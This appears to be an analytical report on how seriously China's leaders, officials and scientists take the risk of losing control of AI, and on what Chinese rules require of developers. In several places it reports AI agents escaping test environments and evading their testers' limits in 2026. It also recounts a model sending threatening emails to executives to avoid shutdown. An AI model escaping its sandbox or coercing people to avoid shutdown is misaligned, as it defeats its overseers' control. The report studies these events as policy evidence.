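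In a passage that People's Daily reprinted in November, Xi also asked how humans should get along with machines once machines begin to think. He told officials to watch both the "intrinsic" and the "derivative" risks of AI, two categories that appear in the 2025 Framework. His speechwriters had probably read it or talked to people who had. If so, an idea that first appeared in official guidance as the last item on a list had reached the general secretary within two years.

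In the speech, Xi compared AI to a *qianlima*, the legendary horse that can run a thousand *li* in a day, and said it should run both fast and steadily, so he was not calling for a slowdown. Xi's horse already has a rider, unlike the runaway wild horse to which Zhang Jun compared AI in 2023. Xi also complained about countries that stretch the idea of national security, which is how Beijing usually describes American export controls.

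Xi is the most powerful person in China, so his words matter more than an ambassador's. Once the general secretary has used a phrase, officials study it, newspapers explain it and ministries quote it when they want money or authority. Xinhua published a commentary on the risk passage within two days. Its title, which People's Daily's website reproduced, translates as "strengthen risk awareness, ensure safety and controllability". An August essay in People's Daily was about the horse, and another on 1 December opened with the line about risk awareness. Chinese officials have therefore had plenty of chances to learn that Xi considers AI risk important. But these essays opened with the less alarming lines, so someone who read only the first paragraph would have learned that AI needs good management, but not that Xi had spoken of losing control of it.

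### What the regulator and the spy chief told officials

Two officials gave long lists of AI's dangers in September 2026, less than two weeks apart, and the lists are surprisingly different.

Wang Lihong, a deputy bureau chief at the CAC, spoke to a domestic audience on 1 September at a press conference for China's annual cybersecurity week. According to Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), Wang named five kinds of risk, and the second was that "extreme loss-of-control risk" had begun to appear. Wang cited the recent escapes by AI agents during safety evaluations as examples. The third risk was that agents with wide access to a user's computer were taking AI from producing harmful content to carrying out harmful acts. Forbidden content, usually the CAC's main concern, came fourth, together with biological research and job losses. Foreign "technological hegemony" was last.

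In 2024 the Framework said only that loss of control could not be ruled out in the future. By September 2026 a CAC official was telling Chinese journalists that the risk had begun to appear and called for a high degree of vigilance. The escapes that summer are the obvious reason for the change.

State Security Minister Chen Yixin published his essay on 13 September. It appeared in China Cyberspace, a magazine the CAC manages, so its readers are mainly officials and people who work with them. Chen described six risks, which the financial site JRJ carried in Chinese:

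| Chen's heading | What he warns of | Who or what causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Cheap fake videos, machine-written text and bot accounts that spread rumours and division | "Hostile forces" |
| Cyberattack | AI that finds software flaws in bulk and links them into attacks on critical infrastructure | Countries and organisations with the best models |
| Espionage | AI tools that gather secrets, and Chinese users who feed sensitive data to foreign AI | Foreign spies and careless users |
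| Technological monopoly | Blacklists, export controls and closed systems that hold other countries back | Countries with a lead in AI |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions for which nobody clearly answers | The technology itself, and laws that lag behind it |
| Warfare | Algorithms that sense, judge and strike more precisely | Rival armed forces |

Chen never uses *shikong* (失控), the Chinese word for loss of control, in his account of the six risks. Five of the risks come from people, usually foreigners, who use AI against China or keep it from China. The remaining risk, listed fifth, comes from the technology itself and consists mostly of biased or unaccountable decisions. Even when Chen discusses AI agents, in the section on espionage, he worries about an outsider taking over a user's device rather than about the agent itself.

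His remedies are consistent with this. UDN's *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅 強調「堅持黨的全面領導」*, a Taiwanese newspaper account, puts the Party's overall leadership first, including its management of the internet and data. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* describes a proposed monitoring platform, regular guides to AI risks and more research on computing chips. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) adds faster legislation and closer coordination among ministries. None of the three accounts mentions AI that resists human control. The closest they come is a proposal to study the potential risks of new technologies, which could include it.

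Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, has drawn broad conclusions from the essay. He told the New York Times that Beijing would approach safety talks with Washington as a contest, not a shared mission. World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治* reports his view that the essay drew a red line against giving up data sovereignty or political security for an international safety agreement.

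Gao may be right about the talks, but Chen's essay is weaker evidence of what China's leaders fear in general. A state security minister would be expected to see foreign enemies. Chen's earlier essay, *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, singled out the Hong Kong security law, more formal security education and a stronger body of security law as achievements. Still, it is informative that he didn't give loss of control its own heading. He easily could have, since he wrote two months after Xi's speech in Shanghai and the essay also sets out Xi's guidance on AI. Evidently Xi's line had not become something every senior official had to list among AI's dangers.

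Wang's list is no better a guide to the leaders' opinion than what Chen says, since both officials describe problems that fall to their own agencies. The CAC would have to deal with an AI that breaks out of its test environment, and Chen's ministry with a foreign spy who uses a chatbot.

### Do foreigners and Chinese officials hear the same thing?

Chinese warnings about losing control of AI are also aimed at a domestic audience, which suggests they are not only diplomacy. The most detailed description of AI seizing power is in guidance written mainly for Chinese readers, and Wang's comments on escaped agents were for the domestic press. Chinese outlets also covered Xi's speech in Shanghai, and Caixin listed the speech among its related stories when it published Chen's essay.

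Standing Committee members, however, have used their most striking language, such as Ding's Pandora's Box and Xi's "loss of control", in front of foreigners. In top-level domestic texts (the 2023 commission meeting, the plenum decision and the Politburo session), they spoke of security, oversight and unprecedented risks but did not describe AI escaping human control. Lower-ranking officials filled in the details. The leaders may be setting a general direction and leaving the specifics to experts, as they do on most technical subjects, or they may be keeping the frightening words for audiences who like to hear them.

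The two audiences also hear different conclusions about what to do because AI is dangerous. Foreigners hear that countries should cooperate, preferably through the United Nations and without export controls, while Chinese officials hear that they should develop AI quickly and manage it well. Neither audience hears a request that Chinese companies build less capable systems.

### A hopeful reading

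MIRI's compilation, published in July 2026, before Chen's essay, presents the record as evidence that China has been willing to engage on AI governance since at least 2017. It includes statements by Xi, Ding, Li and Zhang Jun, and Xi's agreement with President Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. It also includes warnings of extinction from several Chinese scientists.

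The title claims only that there are "signals", and MIRI is right about that. Over several years, Chinese leaders of increasing seniority have repeatedly said that they want international rules for AI. The list gives Americans reason to doubt that Beijing would refuse to discuss the subject.

The compilation is less convincing as evidence of fear, because many of its entries are about cooperation and don't mention danger. A government can want a global AI framework because it fears catastrophe or because it wants more say in how the world uses AI, and Li's remark fits either motive. Also, almost all the official statements on the list were made to foreigners. MIRI leaves out the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is better evidence that Chinese officials have thought about loss of control than half of the entries it includes.

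One objection is that *anquan* in these statements means regime security. China's general security doctrine offers plenty of support for this reading. The State Council's white paper *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025) instructs officials in one heading to put political security first, and in another requires the Party's absolute leadership over security work. Its list of the aims of security policy starts with the Party's hold on power and ends, in fifth place, with keeping emerging fields "safe and reliable." Chen's essay follows the same order, as did the commission in 2023.

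The objection explains most of Chen's essay and much of what the leaders said in 2023. But it doesn't apply where officials refer directly to losing control of AI, as in the Framework's scenario, Wang's reference to escaped agents and Xi's remark about forestalling loss of control.

When Chinese officials say "human control", they may just mean Party control. Chen certainly thinks that the Party should manage AI. This makes little difference to the question of motive, because a leader who worries that AI might escape the Party's control is still worried about losing control of it, however he plans to use it until then.

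### Talk that costs nothing

Another objection is that the warnings are a tactic. While China is behind, its leaders have good reason to talk about danger. If the Americans slow down in response, China catches up, and if they don't, China has lost nothing and looks responsible. On this view, the warnings should fade once Beijing thinks it can win.

Events in January 2025 allow a rough test of this objection. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the expected cost, and confidence in China rose sharply. Ding spoke at Davos the day after the release, before this shift, when China still saw itself as clearly behind. If the objection is right, warnings should have become rarer or milder after the shift.

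Official Chinese warnings about AI have become stronger and more specific, and have come from more senior speakers. At the Politburo session in April 2025, the risks were called unprecedented. That September, the Framework added the risk of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle. In 2026, Xi himself spoke of loss of control, the CAC said the risk had begun to appear, and the Party journal *Qiushi* warned of a threat to human survival. Much of this was addressed to Chinese readers, so a wish to trick the Americans into slowing down would not explain it.

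This test is imperfect because China may never have felt that it had caught up for good. In his essay, Chen concedes that other countries have accumulated advantages in basic theory, model design and computing power. He treats two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as marking a new stage in hacking. Martin notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026) that Chen did not claim anyone had used them against China. If Chinese leaders felt behind again by the summer of 2026, the louder warnings that year are what the objection predicts. The changes made in 2025 are therefore better evidence, because they came when Chinese confidence was high and one of them was in a document that few Americans would read.

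The danger also grew between 2024 and 2026, as AI agents became much more capable and some of them escaped. People who sincerely feared losing control would have sounded more worried by 2026 even if their motives had not changed, and so would officials who first learned of the risk from the news.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in an essay that AI's abilities were advancing faster than its safeguards and called for a slower pace. Chinese officials dismissed the American warnings, and the Global Times called Amodei's hopes of containing China's AI an "unrealistic delusion", according to Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them 'fearmongering'*. Chen's essay, published a day after Amodei's, did not mention the calls for a slowdown, as The Business Times noted in *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*. Beijing might have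 been expected to welcome those calls if its aim had been to get the Americans to slow down.

This counts somewhat against the idea that the warnings are a trick to slow the Americans, but it isn't good evidence that they are sincere either. Amodei wanted democracies to coordinate with each other and keep their lead over China, partly by denying it advanced chips. Any Chinese government would have rejected that, whether or not it feared superintelligence. A proposal with the same terms for both countries would have been a much better test of whether Beijing's warnings are sincere.

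## Do the leaders believe the danger is real?

China's leaders have no reason to act against a catastrophe they think is imaginary. They are unlikely to have worked out a view of superintelligence on their own, so it matters what China's scientists think and whether the leaders listen to them.

### Scientists who fear the worst

Andrew Yao is perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China. He is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and left a long career in the United States in 2004 to teach at Tsinghua University in Beijing. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" (Singer, Elmgren and Guest 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). In June 2025 he warned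 that large models would deceive people once they became intelligent enough. He gave the example of a model that had tried to avoid shutdown by sending threatening emails to company executives (Fu 2025, *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*).

Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI would pose a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. That year he also signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. In a 2024 interview he said that a superintelligence might see humans the way humans see ants. MIRI also quotes him as saying at an April 2026 panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders that nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

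Xue Lan, a policy scholar also at Tsinghua, advises the State Council. In 2023, he and Yao co-wrote a paper with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They warned that unchecked AI could end in human extinction, and they asked big technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. When Xue speaks for himself, he tends to talk about institutions. On the Sanders panel, he complained that international agreements on AI were too fragmented to work well.

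### Do they mean it?

Chinese experts cannot say whatever they like in public. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* explains that sensible ones keep quiet about beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, and that some prominent people repeat messages officials have told them to promote. But experts have considerable freedom on questions the leadership has not settled, and AI catastrophe seems to be one of them. For AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), a researcher collected 61 Chinese articles about four Western essays on superintelligence. About 85 percent took no position on the essays, and the researcher found no coherent state line. Many of the articles left out criticism of the Communist Party, most likely because their writers and editors censored themselves.

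The warnings are also unlikely to be meant to deceive foreigners. Many were given in Chinese to entirely Chinese audiences at events in China, and nobody promoted them abroad. Vanity is a more plausible motive, since some experts may want to be counted among the world's farsighted scientists. That is most likely for people who took up the subject recently and have little to say about it. It is less likely for Yao, who was already raising safety in talks around 2020, before ChatGPT made it fashionable.

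Some experts who warn about AI have money at stake. Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of neural networks, even though the networks were still rudimentary. He might be right, but he is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a financial reason to stress the danger.

A better test is what experts do with the resources they control. Zhou Bowen, who runs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, says safety should improve as fast as capability, and his laboratory has one of the largest groups of safety researchers in China. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has called for as much investment in handling the risks as in development, yet his academy has produced little safety research. This doesn't prove that Huang is insincere, but outsiders have more reason to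 believe Zhou.

### How a warning reaches the Politburo

Scholars have more influence over AI policy in China than in the United States, where technology executives dominate the debate. Xue chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, and Zeng is a member. The committee wrote the 2021 code of ethics, and Xi later adopted its phrase about human control, as Sheehan (2024) points out in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*. This suggests that the committee's ideas can reach top leaders, though Xi may have adopted the phrase without sharing the fear behind it.

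A few scientists have addressed the Politburo. Gao Wen, then a leading computer scientist at Peking University, led its first study session on AI in 2018. In a 2021 paper on artificial general intelligence, he, Huang and others argued that a machine able to keep improving itself would lead to catastrophe unless people took countermeasures. But the paper appeared three years after the study session, so it is poor evidence of what the Politburo heard. By 2024 Gao was describing such machines as a distant possibility.

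The second briefing is more suggestive. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, addressed the Politburo in April 2025. Three months later, in a Shanghai speech, he warned that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control", and that rushing AI into use would probably weaken human oversight. *Special Edition* (2025), by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, notes that he had not spoken publicly about such risks before. He may have told the Politburo the same thing in April, or he may have reached that view afterwards.

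Foreign scientists also meet Chinese leaders. Hinton, who says publicly that AI may escape human control, met Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai and a Politburo member, in July 2025. Concordia AI thinks it likely that Hinton raised the subject, but the official summary does not specify which risks they discussed.

Some warnings do not seem to reach the top leaders. At the World Internet Conference in November 2025, which the CAC organises, Zeng and about 40 other experts released a report on AI risks, including threats to human survival. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety.

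### An institute without a budget

The scientists' biggest success is CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues trace it to the Bletchley summit of November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced their own AI safety institutes. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese experts welcomed the idea of a Chinese counterpart. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and some set up websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute.

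The government avoided choosing between them. CnAISDA is a network of existing bodies, which opened in Paris in February 2025 on the sidelines of an international AI summit. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) names eight founders:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
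- the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry
- the China Center for Information Industry Development, under the same ministry

CnAISDA mainly represents China in talks with foreign institutes, and it also advises the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not test AI models for dangerous abilities, although some of its members do. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, its telephone number was at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name reverses the order.

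Singer and colleagues judge that the government backs CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) similarly points out that the international network of safety institutes had left China out. This explanation is convincing because a government that wanted little more than to join those discussions would create roughly this kind of body.

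However, CnAISDA used its launch document to ask for early warning thresholds for AI that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". China could have joined the conversation without raising this subject, since France and India had announced their own institutes a month earlier without discussing whether advanced AI might be hard to control. CnAISDA's founders evidently cared about these risks, and the government was at least willing to let them say so abroad.

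Singer and colleagues also suggest that the group may have influenced Xi, because the Politburo study session that called for monitoring and early warning came two months after the group's launch. The evidence is thin. The July 2024 plenum had already asked for monitoring and early warning against biological hazards, so these are ordinary tools of Chinese disaster policy. The scientist who briefed the session also came from a university that is not among CnAISDA's listed founders.

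In July 2025, an NDRC official publicly confirmed that CnAISDA had government support. That October, the same researchers wrote in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that CnAISDA had so far taken little substantive action against large-scale risks. Its main event at the 2026 Shanghai conference was a closed-door discussion for about 70 Chinese and foreign participants. Yao opened the discussion by naming "long-horizon loss of control" as one of three main kinds of risk, along with misuse and the erosion of human thinking.

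### Faster or slower?

The leaders also hear from people who want AI to advance faster. Weeks after DeepSeek released its breakthrough model in January 2025, its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met both Xi and Premier Li Qiang. Fu describes a group of "accelerationist" advisers who see AI as a cure for China's economic troubles. Ji Mo, chief China economist at the bank DBS, has argued that AI's contribution to growth could partly offset population ageing. Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed programme to develop artificial general intelligence, complains that enthusiasm for large models has pushed basic research aside, which is an argument for changing direction rather than slowing down.

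On the other side, Yao and Zhou Bowen called at the 2024 Shanghai conference for an urgent shift of research effort towards safety. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants a law letting the State Council suspend development of AI technology that might threaten human survival. He would set strict conditions on this power to prevent abuse. He admits that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a general AI law at all.

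Many people don't fit into either camp. Huang signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but later said that the answer to a sharp spear was a stronger shield, not a blunter spear. Opinions also differ within a single institution. A commentary published by Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy treats "existential risks" as an American way of framing the problem that makes Silicon Valley's companies essential partners in solving it. Yet the centre's deputy director, Xiao Qian, argued in April 2025 that China and the United States should build trust in order to address "the existential risks of AI". A leader could therefore find expert support for almost any policy on AI.

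### Experts who think AI is oversold

Many Chinese experts have doubted that AI is powerful enough to worry about. Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, complained that people took isolated successes out of context and promised too much. In April 2025 Sun Weimin, the chief engineer of the CAC, said there was still a significant gap before large models could serve as real tools of production. An official who believed that was unlikely to worry about the same models seizing power.

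Economists also had doubts. Wu Xiaoying of Peking University compared AI to earlier computers, which companies bought in huge numbers long before productivity statistics showed any benefit. Others warned that provinces were wasting money on duplicate projects. Xi himself raised this concern in July 2025, when he asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and new energy vehicles.

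Doubts about AI's abilities are now harder to defend, however, because AI agents do long and difficult work and some have broken out of test environments. Official opinion has shifted even at Sun's own agency, where Wang Lihong warned about escaped agents less than a year and a half after Sun's remark. Officials can also doubt that AI will pay off for investors and still fear that it is dangerous.

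### An optimistic public

Ordinary Chinese people seem fairly relaxed about AI. In a 2025 KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69 percent of respondents in China said that its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent in the United States. *Where are China's AI doomers?*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, offers several explanations. Chinese companies have put AI into everyday services and mostly offer it for free, and people who have watched their country grow rich associate new technology with progress. Some parents said they let their children use AI toys because they trusted the government not to permit harmful ones.

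The state also encourages this optimism. Censors have removed posts about self-driving car crashes, and state media have compared people who worry about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. So the polls may partly reflect what people are allowed to read. Either way, China's leaders face little public pressure to prevent an AI catastrophe, so if they fear one, that fear probably did not come from the public.

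The most detailed evidence about educated young people is now more than two years old. In April 2024 Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University, the two universities that train much of China's elite. They recruited the students through online forums open only to each university and paid them a few yuan each. These were the answers to six of the nine questions:

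| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed | Neutral or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 7% | 12% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 6% | 9% |
| AI will be developed safely without US–China cooperation | 26% | 61% | 14% |
| The world should pause large-scale AI development for at least six months | 35% | 43% | 21% |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 33% | 18% |
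| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17% | 64% | 19% |

In response to another question, 31 percent said they worried about how AI might affect their everyday lives. When students ranked possible causes of human extinction, AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. When they ranked the dangers of AI, surveillance and loss of privacy came first, but existential risk received the second-largest number of first-choice votes. The two rankings are consistent, because the students could think AI unlikely to kill everyone and still consider that the worst thing it might do.

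Americans were more worried. In a 2023 YouGov poll, around 60 percent supported a pause. But that poll was a year older and covered ordinary adults, so nationality may not explain the whole gap.

Some of the students may have been careful in their answers, since they gave their WeChat names to be paid, and the large majorities for regulation and for cooperation with the United States match government policy. They had less reason to hide a fear of extinction, which was not a sensitive subject. Still, they were students answering before AI agents became widespread, and the people who run China are mostly a generation or two older. The survey shows that in 2024 fear of AI catastrophe was a minority view even among the people most likely to have read about it.

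### What would count as direct evidence?

No record of the leaders discussing the danger in private, such as the minutes of a Standing Committee meeting, is publicly known. Such a record would be the best evidence of what they believe. Zheng's notes for his Politburo briefing would show what the members had heard, and an internal estimate of the chance of catastrophe would be better evidence than the notes, but neither is publicly known.

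Outsiders have to rely mostly on official summaries. According to DigiChina, the fullest public account of the April 2025 Politburo session is a report by Xinhua, the state news agency.

Specialists were cautious in interpreting Xi's public speech in Shanghai in July 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of their comments, Rebecca Arcesati says Xi probably meant AI systems going wrong when he spoke of "loss of control". She finds it unclear whether the leaders worry about misalignment, where an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. She also mentions that Xi warned about loss of control at a Politburo session in January 2026. That warning is better evidence than the Shanghai speech, because he was addressing the people who run the country. But the session was about future technologies in general, and Arcesati does not treat the remark as specifically about AI, although the New York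 Times reported it that way.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks that Chinese decision-makers used to treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem because China's models lagged behind. She sees more attention to safety now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, but can't tell whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

The nearest thing to an official estimate of the danger comes from CAICT, one of CnAISDA's founders. In November 2025 it published a method for ranking AI risks by how much harm they would do, how likely they are and how mature the technology is. Concordia AI reports that CAICT gave loss of control over artificial general intelligence a "medium-low priority", below leaks of data from chatbots, because it would do very great harm but was unlikely in the near term.

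CAICT is a think tank, and it made this judgment before the escapes of 2026, so the leaders may well take the danger more seriously now. Even in 2025, CAICT recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

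## What do China's rules require of AI developers to prevent loss of control?

No published Chinese rule can delay or forbid the training of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models of its time. The binding rules mostly apply when a company offers AI to the public, and their main purpose is to control content. A mandatory standard for AI agents would come closer to dealing with loss of control, but officials approved work on it only in July 2026.

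| Measure | Who is behind it | Legal force | What a developer must do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules (2023) | CAC and six other agencies | Binding | Register and pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public | Warnings, suspension of the service, fines under other laws |
| Policy on AI agents (May 2026) | CAC, NDRC and industry ministry | Guidance | Very little until regulators write detailed requirements | None stated |
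| Agent safety standard (in drafting) | National standards administration, with the CAC in charge | Binding once adopted | Not yet settled | Loss of the right to sell a product that fails |
| General AI law | No published government bill | None yet | Nothing yet | None yet |
| AI Safety Commitments (2024, updated 2025) | State-backed industry alliance | Voluntary | Test models before and after release | None |
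| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (2025) | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Voluntary | Restrict or stop work on models that cross "red lines" | None |

### Content comes first

To pass the assessment for chatbots, a company must show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, deals fairly in commercial settings, respects people's rights and is reasonably transparent and reliable (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). These requirements don't cover whether the model would help someone build a weapon or would resist being switched off.

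The assessment has delayed companies' products. In 2023 they held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules, and they released several major products once the rules took effect that August, according to Outlook India, which retells a Reuters report. The delay hurt because China was then trying to catch up with ChatGPT. Although the final rules were softer than the draft, Beijing had shown that it would slow down AI companies to protect something it cared about, mainly control over content.

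The Chinese government has made no comparable sacrifice to reduce catastrophic risk. Developers face registration, tests and audits over content, but they have only the guidance in the AI Safety Governance Framework for catastrophic risk. China's first national standards on AI security, published in final form in 2025, also dealt with current harms rather than the risks of frontier models, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* noted.

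Emergency planning is a partial exception. The national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophe. TC260 followed with a guide to AI emergencies, which sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that the guide barely mentions frontier risks. A company could follow it closely and still have no plan for an AI that copies itself to other servers.

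Another problem is that the chatbot assessment comes just before release. A model can escape earlier, while its developer is still testing it, as the incidents of summer 2026 showed. A company that trains a dangerous model and uses it only in-house doesn't need the CAC's approval.

### The agent policy

The May 2026 policy on AI agents deals much more directly with systems that act on their own. The CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued it on 8 May as "implementation opinions", a type of document that sets out what officials should work on. News reports have said it requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The full English translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* is less demanding. Under a heading about improving the "toolchain", it calls for such tools to be developed but doesn't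 specify by whom, so it would be hard to say that a company without them had broken a rule.

The policy also sorts decisions into those only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's permission, and those an agent may make alone. For example, an agent might compare flights without asking but need permission to pay for one. Users keep the right to know what the agent decides and have the final say over it. This is a sensible protection against people gradually handing over control, though it will be hard to apply to an agent that takes thousands of steps in an afternoon.

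In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where companies may use agents, and can require registration, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, companies mostly assess themselves. This approach sorts agents by use rather than capability. A small model that helps a bank check loans could therefore face stricter rules than a frontier model that writes office memos, although the frontier model is far more likely to be able to escape. Recalls would work much better for a faulty medical assistant than for an agent that had already copied itself elsewhere.

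The policy does not mention fines. The closest it comes to a penalty is a voluntary scheme in which industry groups rate companies' conduct and discipline those that abuse the technology or hide defects.

Most of the policy's articles, 24 of 38, promote uses of agents or help the industry grow. Under one of them, agents would dispatch electricity and maintain the power grid. Geopolitechs describes the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". It also reports that many Chinese experts find stories of runaway agents unrealistic, because people can cap an agent's computing power and spending, restrict its access or shut it down. The escapes of 2026 cast doubt on this view, since those agents got past the limits their testers had set.

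### A standard companies would have to obey

Concern about agents had grown quickly because of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. China's computer emergency response team warned that the agent might misunderstand its user and delete emails or important production data. Central regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. In the second half of April alone, a national database recorded 111 security flaws associated with OpenClaw, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*.

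Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* predicted that the episode would speed up work on agent standards, and it seems to have been right. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page report from a major standards body that mapped 11 threats from agents and proposed eight new standards. In July the national standards administration approved the drafting of a mandatory standard, "Basic Requirements for the Security of Agent Applications".

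Its lead drafters are the state-owned telecoms company China Mobile, a government standards institute and the emergency response team. Xinhua's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026) lists the dangers that prompted it, including information leaks, uncontrolled permissions, misuse of tools and agents that stray from what their users intended. The standard is meant to turn broad safety principles into requirements that inspectors can test, and to give regulators a legal basis for deciding which agents may enter the market.

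Most Chinese AI standards are only recommended, although China Briefing's *China's draft standard on AI application security classification* explains that they can become obligations in practice. By contrast, China's Standardization Law bars companies from selling a product or providing a service that fails a mandatory standard.

This standard will be China's first binding rule aimed at loss of control if its tests require agents to show that they stay inside their barriers and stop when told to. If the tests cover only data leaks and passwords, it will be an ordinary cybersecurity rule. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) predicts that the new agent standards will extend Chinese regulation beyond content and training data to systems that act autonomously. But the mandatory standard covers only agents offered to the public, so it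 would not apply to an agent that a laboratory uses privately to build its next model.

### The general AI law

China removed a general AI law from its legislative agenda for 2025 and chose to use pilots, standards and narrower rules instead. In its annual report in March 2026, the legislature promised only further research on AI legislation, according to *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (Cao and Jiang, 2026). In May the State Council promised to accelerate a comprehensive AI law. But its plan for the year listed 14 bills to send to the legislature, and none was an AI law, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026).

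Since then the NDRC has twice promised to move faster. Its spokesman Jiang Yi did so in the summer, when he also discussed AI's effects on the economy and jobs, according to 信報's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. On 3 November another NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, spoke of a "basic and comprehensive" law and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) pointed out that China still had no national AI law. Both promises come from the ministry responsible for growth, which is perhaps a bad sign for anyone hoping for strict limits.

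Several groups of legal scholars, most recently at Nanjing University and Zhejiang University, have written model laws, but these have no official standing. Zhou Hui's proposal to let the State Council suspend dangerous AI development has no official standing either. Legislators added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, but according to Concordia AI it created no new legal requirements.

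The Party doesn't need a specific law to stop a company. In November 2020, regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, days before what would have been the largest stock market debut in history. Beijing could probably end a training run with a phone call. But officials would have to know that something was wrong, and no published rule requires a developer to tell them that a model in training has acquired dangerous abilities.

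### What companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed AI Safety Commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards, including by deliberately attacking them, and fix the problems they found. The alliance updated the text in July 2025, when CnAISDA hosted a safety session at the Shanghai conference. Under the new version, companies should assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. Five of its signatories were new.

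The commitments don't specify what result would make a model too dangerous to release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, three Chinese companies, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI, had already agreed to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not stay below it. Zhang and colleagues report that none of the three has published such a policy. Companies outside China have broken the promise too, as eight of the summit's 20 signatories had failed to keep it. In February 2026, Anthropic, which did publish a policy, dropped its commitment to pause development.

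The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released in July 2025, sets "yellow lines", which are early warnings, and "red lines", which mark unacceptable risk, for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A developer is supposed to predict a model's abilities before training it, test the model before release and monitor it afterwards. If the model crosses a yellow line, the developer is supposed to add protections and oversight, and if it crosses a red line, the developer may have to restrict its release or suspend development. The laboratory tested recent frontier models against these lines in 2025 and found that none had crossed a red line.

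This is much closer to what a government afraid of losing control of AI would want than any of the CAC's binding rules. A state-backed laboratory helped write it, so the government probably doesn't object to the idea. But it is meant only as an example for other developers, and a company that ignores it will face no consequences.

### Who tests for catastrophe, and what they find

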